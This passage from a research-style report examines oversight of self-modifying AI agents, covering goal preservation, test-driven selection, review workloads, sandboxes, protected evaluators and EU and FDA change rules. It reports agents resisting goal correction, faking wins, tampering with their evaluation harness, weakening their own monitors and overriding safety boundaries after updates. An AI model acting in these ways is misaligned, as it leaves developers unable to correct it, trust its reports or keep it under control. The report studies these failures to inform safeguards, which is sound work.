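| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | 6 | 6 | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its changed self | 6 | 1 | Resists correction |

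The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because it will be satisfied afterwards. The ignorant agent is indifferent, since it expects to go on playing as well as before. Only the realistic agent predicts that its changed self would stop trying to win, and counts this as a loss. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal will make only changes that leave its later actions optimal by the original goal. In their notation, it chooses the action $a_t$ with the highest value of

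$$Q_t(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

where $u_t$ is its present utility function, $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, and $\gamma$, which is 0.9 in the example, makes later utility count for less. The expectation takes into account how the agent will act after any changes to itself.

Under the theorem, an agent preserves a bad goal as faithfully as a good one. If the developers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem also doesn't rule out another way to cheat, in which the chess program could keep its goal but alter the game to report wins that never happened.

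A further condition is that the agent must always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens when its choices are only nearly the best. Suppose each choice may fall short of the best one by up to $\epsilon$ in total discounted utility. When the agent considers a change to itself, a loss of $X$ that begins at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}X$. It may therefore accept a change that will eventually cost it as much as

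$$f(t) = \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most utility the agent could have if it can earn at most 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the possible loss starts at 0.01 out of 10. It grows to about 0.1 after 22 steps and 1 after 44, and by step 67 the agent may have lost everything. By comparison, an agent that always chooses perfectly but whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs.

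These are worst cases, not predictions for every such agent. Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can change anything about itself and that nobody corrects it. Agents built on language models don't calculate utilities like this, so the formula can't predict how they will do. But they do choose their changes imperfectly, and a benchmark run straight after an edit doesn't measure how that edit will affect later ones.

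### What a test preserves

An agent will preserve its current goal if it judges each rewrite by that goal and predicts the consequences correctly, whereas a system that judges rewrites by a test preserves only what the test measures.

Suppose the developers' real goal is the sum of two parts. The measured part is the number of bugs fixed, and the unmeasured part includes caution with users' files. An edit that removes a safety question makes the agent faster, so the agent fixes one more bug within the time limit and the outer loop is more likely to keep the edit. If each accepted edit adds 1 to the measured part and takes 1.5 from the unmeasured part, then after 20 edits the score has risen by 20 but the unmeasured part has fallen by 30, leaving the agent 10 points worse by the developers' standard.

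Many edits, such as a better line editor, probably either have no effect on what the test doesn't measure or improve it. But selecting edits by test score doesn't favor them over harmful edits with the same score.

Offline search accepts changes on the same basis, so it has the same problem until the search ends. A self-modifying agent may keep changing itself for much longer, and the test usually doesn't measure the quality of its future changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the benchmark out of the agent's reach, which protects the part of the goal that the benchmark measures but not the rest.

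### Recovery and earlier versions

Systems that keep an archive can build on an earlier version when a change turns out badly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best lineage recovered from two drops in its score. Schmidhuber describes an older method, the success-story algorithm, which periodically undid any self-changes that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. When it evaluated a change, it included the effects of later changes that the earlier one had made possible.

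Both methods depend on a measurable drop in score. If a version loses a safety rule and its score goes up, nothing prompts the outer loop to revert, and it is more likely to build on that version. Restoring one component may not be enough either. An agent may turn a bad note into a skill and then into a tool, so deleting the note leaves the tool in place. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs reach everything that came from a bad change.

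Most of Gödel Agent's runs recovered from setbacks in task performance, and 86% finished no worse than they began, but safety may not recover in the same way. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that learn from stored experience in simulated household and web tasks. In the household setting, the success rate of attacks on the agent, measured every 20 learning steps, rose sharply at first and then stayed high. No model returned to its original level of safety, and safety continued to fall in longer runs of over 800 steps.

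The difference probably comes from feedback. Gödel Agent could measure its maths score and respond when the score fell, but an agent that receives no information about its safety has no way to tell that it needs a repair.

### The unchanged base model

Another reason for optimism is that scaffold edits don't change the base model's weights, so the model keeps whatever values its training produced. A well-trained model may refuse to write a harmful rule, or may ignore one it finds in its instructions.

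In the sequences that Das and colleagues selected, the failure rate of updated agents on safety tests varied with the model: 60.8% with Kimi K2.5, 40.8% with Grok 4.3 and 30.0% with GPT 5.6 Luna. But each updated agent had the same weights as the unchanged copy that passed all of its tests. An agent's behaviour depends on its scaffold as well as its model, so it can change even when the weights stay the same.

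The changes also affected how the model reasoned. In 480 records of Kimi K2.5's reasoning, the updated agents overrode a safety boundary 39.2% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the unchanged agents. The updated agents also kept an unsupported claim 69.6% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the unchanged agents. The model's training was the same in both cases, but its new instructions, memories and tools led it to apply that training differently.

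### Self-modification aimed at safety

Developers could also use self-modification to make agents safer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest adding safety and transparency to the criteria for judging new versions, so that agents would develop better safeguards just as they developed better editing tools. This addresses the problem of unmeasured goals most directly, because selection would then favor versions that preserve whatever the developers add to the test.

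Agents can learn to score well on a safety test without becoming safer. Even updates meant to improve safety may be too narrow. Das and colleagues found that GPT 5.6 Luna often wrote updates that strengthened safety in one situation but gave it less priority elsewhere. Developers would therefore need to test safety in situations far from the ones that prompted the update, including some the agent has never encountered.

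## Where people can inspect, approve or reverse a change

Safety tests catch only the failures that someone thought to test for, so developers also need oversight points where a person or an independent check can inspect, block or reverse a change. The number of these points and the work each one takes depend mostly on when a change takes effect.

### From the objective to the release

In all three approaches, people begin by choosing the objective and the parts that the system may edit. Preventing mistakes at this stage takes little effort, because one decision covers every later change. Lin and colleagues, for example, confined their Evolve Agent to a single folder. For an agent that edits itself while it works, this initial choice may be the last human decision before a change reaches a real task.

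Developers can also let an agent change too much. Robeyns and colleagues let SICA improve its tools, its helper agents and its oversight mechanisms. An agent could weaken the program that watches it without any bad intent. For instance, running that program less often might save money, and SICA's selection rule rewards savings.

People can next review a change when it is proposed. As in Agentic Harness Engineering, the improver in HarnessCompass records the purpose and predicted effects of every edit. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also have it explain why it changed that component and not another. A human reviewer could use these records to decide what to read first. Offline search and self-modification between versions can both pause for this review. An agent that modifies itself in the middle of a task can write the same record, but pausing for review delays its user.

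Testing in isolation limits the damage that a change no one has read can do. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do to the computer it runs on, and set a strict time limit for each run. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave hyperagents a restricted workspace, limited memory and no general internet access.

A sandbox limits the damage from a faulty edit but does not detect the fault. According to *Beneath the Surface* (2026), the initial validation step in Hyperagents checks only that the edited files contain valid Python. The next step admits any eligible version that completes its evaluation, even if it scores below its parent. A line editor that deletes the wrong line can pass both steps. An agent that changes itself while running can also work in a sandbox, but it usually needs the user's real files there to be useful.

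Selection is automatic in most of these systems, so people influence it mainly by choosing what the tests measure. Robeyns and colleagues propose adding safety tests to SICA's benchmarks, which each agent would have to pass before making the next change. If the developers instead averaged a safety test with the four existing benchmarks, a drop in a new version's safety score from 1.0 to 0.8 would lower the average by 0.04 and SICA's utility by 0.02. The version could make up for this by working 24 seconds faster per problem or costing 80 cents less. A minimum safety score that no gain in speed can offset would prevent this trade.

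With offline search and self-modification between versions, a person can read the chosen version before its release. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Code Is the Body*, build this review step into a personal agent called Enoch. Enoch edits an isolated copy of its own code, runs its tests and publishes the result for review, and a person decides whether to merge it. If the person rejects the change, the running agent stays the same.

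Enoch passed all 753 of its software tests, which shows that the mechanism works. Zhao and Zhao did not measure how much review Enoch requires or how good its proposals are. They also acknowledge that the program that writes the changes has wider file access than a production system should allow. A person controls the merge, but the agent could still do damage before then.

Running self-modification has no separate release. In Exo, the guardian takes the reviewer's place, and by default it checks only that the code builds.

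### During use and afterwards

While a SICA agent runs, an overseer model checks on it every 30 seconds by default and after important events. The overseer reads a shortened record of the agent's messages, tool calls and helper agents. It can send the agent a message or, in serious cases, cancel the run. One round of self-improvement can take about an hour, so the overseer has around 120 chances to intervene.

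The overseer's instructions are mostly about agents that get stuck, repeat work or wander from the task, so the overseer judges how the work is going more than whether the new code is correct. Developers can run the overseer on a different model from the agent's, which may help it catch mistakes that the agent's model would miss. People can also follow every event through a web page.

Robeyns and colleagues consider this kind of observation strong protection as long as the model's weights don't change, because hiding messages in its written reasoning would then be difficult, though not impossible. They think observation alone would clearly be inadequate if a system also retrained its model.

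This argument deals with deliberate concealment, but honest mistakes can also look harmless. Das and colleagues' monitor often classified them as harmless when agents had changed their tools. Anyone monitoring the agent therefore also needs to read the code of its new tools.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records each agent's parent, code changes and test results, so developers can trace a fault and restore an earlier version. Enoch automatically restores its previous version if an update fails its health checks.

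Restoring an agent's old code does not undo actions the new code has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Eureka* (Wong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds specialised agents for scientific research. In this system, a task that runs in parallel with others may not take an irreversible action in the outside world until its results pass validation. A similar rule for tools that an agent makes itself would let it draft an email with an untested tool but not send it.

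Eureka also records what each accepted result depends on. When someone finds a mistake in a result, the system withdraws that result and everything built on it, but keeps the old records for reference. The same method could deal with a bad note that an agent has turned into a skill and then into a tool. But it works only if the records are complete, and an agent that reads a note before writing a tool may not record the connection.

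The table sets out the oversight points at each stage.

| Stage | Offline search | Self-modification between versions | Running self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and editable parts | People decide before the search | People decide before the first round | People decide before deployment |
| Proposal | A person can read each design or wait for the final one | A person can read each edit before the test | The agent usually loads the edit before anyone reads it |
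| Testing in isolation | Sandbox and benchmark | Sandbox and benchmark | Often only a check that the code loads or builds |
| Selection | Tests that people chose | Tests that people chose, which also decide who writes the next version | Usually the agent's own judgement |
| Release | A person can read the one chosen design | A person can read the chosen version | No separate release |
| Use | The code stays as inspected | The code stays as inspected until the next version | A monitor can warn or stop the agent, but the code may change between checks |
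| Reversal | Reinstall the previous release | Return to a version in the archive | Restore an earlier component, if the system saved it |

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an offline search tries 80 designs and the developers release one. They need to read only that design. Even if two people each spend a full day on it, the review takes 16 hours of work per release.

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents in a run. Developers who release just the best agent have only its code to review. They might instead want to approve every edit before the new agent can write a successor. At ten minutes per edit, the reviews would take about 13 hours. The SWE-bench run lasted two weeks, so one person could do them in about an hour a day.

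Now suppose an agent handles 500 tasks a day and makes two lasting edits to itself during each. The number of hours needed to read them is

$$\frac{500 \times 2 \times 10}{60} \approx 167$$

That is a full day's work for 21 people, and another 1,000 edits arrive the next day. Live-SWE-agent created about three temporary tools per problem, so two edits per task is not an extreme assumption. But Exo needed no new edits to train its second character, so the number of edits per task may fall as an agent does more similar work.

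Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". They add that safeguards such as sandboxes may become strained or infeasible as these systems grow more capable. Their own runs have not reached that speed. A person who spent ten minutes on each edit could review one hundred rounds in about 17 hours, although large rewrites would take longer. An agent that edits itself on every task is much harder to keep up with than one that produces a new version every few hours.

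A reviewer can also spend ten minutes on a change and still review it poorly. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) says that reviews get worse when approval requests come too often or leave too little time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) finds no strong evidence that human approval steps work. It cites Green (2022), who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not do what the policies asked.

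*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes checking whether reviewers can decide freely, without a forced default or an unmanageable queue, and whether their decisions have any effect. Its author's approval queue failed this check. If an agent has already loaded a new tool, rejecting the tool has no effect unless the rejection also unloads it.

### What can stand in for reading every edit

Reviewers can limit their reading to the risky edits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and sending actions to people when they are unusual, irreversible or likely to have a large effect. If 5% of the 1,000 daily edits go to a person, reading them takes a little over eight hours a day.

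The savings depend on sorting the edits correctly. If 20 of the 1,000 daily edits are harmful and the sorting rule recognises 80% of them, four harmful edits a day go through unread. The length of an edit is a poor guide, since a harmful edit can be as short as "always edit without asking". A better rule would have a person review every change to permissions or safety checks, however short.

Eureka identifies the cause of a recurring problem and looks for the smallest kind of change that would solve it. Small, low-risk changes can go ahead within set limits. The system escalates structural changes to a higher-level program called the Meta-Agent. These include changes to an agent's checks or to the division of work between agents. No change may alter the sealed evaluator or the terms of the original task.

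But the Meta-Agent is a program, so escalation in Eureka does not mean that a person looks at the change. Wong and colleagues compared four policies for changing agents, and this one had the highest success rate, 60.55%, and the lowest median cost. These results are evidence that the policy is efficient, but they do not measure how many dangerous changes the Meta-Agent stops. *HarnessX* can send edits above a chosen level of risk to a person, but its experiments did not use this option.

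Developers could also delay human review until an edit is likely to last. Garralda-Barrio proposes that each component an agent creates should start as experimental, then become validated, trusted and finally canonical as evidence accumulates. Developers can withdraw a component that stops working well. Suppose an agent may use an experimental tool only in the task it was written for, and only one edit in 50 goes further. Reviewers would have 20 edits a day to read, which would take about three hours and 20 minutes. An experimental tool can still do harm during its first task.

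Reading a random sample helps a reviewer estimate how common a fault is. If 20 of the 1,000 edits share a fault, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. If only one edit has the fault, the chance is 5%. Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring fault but will usually miss a single disastrous edit.

A program can check every edit, but this takes time and the program makes mistakes too. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) tests an agent's proposed rules before adopting them, by replaying earlier tasks where possible and otherwise by trying the rules on new ones. Making the agent wait for these checks made runs take roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. During development, the models that judged the agent's work penalised it for using harmless, read-only tools. They blamed these tools in 14% of the explanations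 sampled, and wrongly gave 31 scores of zero.

The same study found that checking each rule separately did not stop the whole set of rules from getting worse. The optimizer in *HarnessX* had this problem on both customer-service tasks and research questions. Five edits of the same type passed the check, and the score fell by 14% after the sixth. Developers therefore also need to compare the whole agent with its original version periodically.

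These methods still leave people some material to review, and developers can measure how well they review it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among the approval requests. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about 30% of real errors, provided that the planted ones are equally hard to spot. The paper also recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer, above which the system must slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Without these measures, approvals soon mean very little, although slowing down is unattractive to a company that pays for fast agents.

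### Whether the evaluator should stay out of reach

Most of these safeguards assume that the agent cannot change the program that judges it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that a fixed outer loop makes Hyperagents more stable and safer but limits how fully the system can modify itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest a part that the agent cannot modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

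This protection is mainly meant to prevent cheating, which is a practical concern. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found tampering in the released materials of all five systems it examined, some of it in ancestors of final agents produced dozens of rounds later. A protected evaluator also saves reviewers work, because they can inspect it once and rely on it for every version.

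One argument against a fixed test is that agents eventually have little left to learn from it. Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues think the fixed tasks and scoring may be one reason. A fixed evaluator also preserves its designers' mistakes. For example, if past decisions about conference papers were biased, an agent that learns to predict them will reproduce the bias.

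The best evidence on what a fixed outer loop costs comes from an experiment on a different part of it, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started some hyperagents with random selection and let them rewrite the rule. In every run, the agents arrived at a version of a well-known formula, which ranks each version by

$$s + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}$$

Here $s$ is the version's score on a common scale, $n$ is the number of its children, $N$ is the total number of children in the archive, and $w$ sets how much to favour versions with few children. Suppose $N$ is 20 and $w$ is 0.2. A version that scores 0.7 and has eight children gets 0.82, while one that scores 0.5 and has none gets 0.85, so the lower-scoring version goes first.

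The final agents' average scores across paper review and robot rewards were 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the rule they could rewrite and 0.532 with the fixed, human-designed rule. With five runs each, the differences were not statistically significant. The agents also started from random selection, so the experiment did not test whether they could improve on the human-designed rule. Still, there is no sign yet that keeping this rule fixed holds the system back. An editable evaluator would be harder to study, because scores from before and after a change to it would not be comparable.

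People can change an evaluator that the agent itself cannot modify. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution over a Menu* (2026) describes a search system called RoboPhD, whose improver ends each round by writing requests to the human operator. It asked for clearer diagnostics and better documentation, and often for a way to try out the search service that its agents would use. The operator added this feature, and in the most successful run the improver mentioned it in 14 of its 19 reports.

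With this arrangement, the test environment can improve only as fast as people attend to it. It seems reasonable to accept that limit to get a score people can trust. RoboPhD also has a little-tested feature that might automate the operator's part. Using it would speed up the search but remove one of the few points where a person has to approve a change.

Developers can also test whether a final evaluation is sealed off. Wong and colleagues propose changing its hidden contents and repeating the run with every source of randomness fixed. If the two runs differ before the design is final, information has leaked. The test is hard to do when the model runs on a provider's servers, where developers may not control the randomness. It also can't detect an earlier leak, such as a developer seeing the hidden questions before designing the search.

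### Changes approved in advance

People can approve a range of changes in advance instead of reviewing each one. European and American law both have rules for this kind of approval for software that changes after it goes on sale.

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires a high-risk AI system to go through a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), when a high-risk system continues to learn after it reaches the market, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

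The act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. Congress gave it this power in December 2022 through section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance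 covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make.

Neither the EU act nor the FDA rules specifically address agents that rewrite their own code. The European exception is for systems that "continue to learn", and it is unclear from the act whether an agent that writes itself a new tool is learning. The act's definition of a substantial modification is broad enough to include a code change, whoever writes it. But a bug-fixing agent is usually neither a high-risk system nor a medical device, so neither set of rules would normally apply.

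The approach could still work for such an agent if its developers kept the plan narrow. For example, a plan might allow new tools for editing files, require each one to pass a fixed set of tests, and forbid any change to permissions. Reviewers would read the plan once and then check that the agent followed it. If the plan instead allowed any change that raised the benchmark score, reviewers would have nothing specific to approve.
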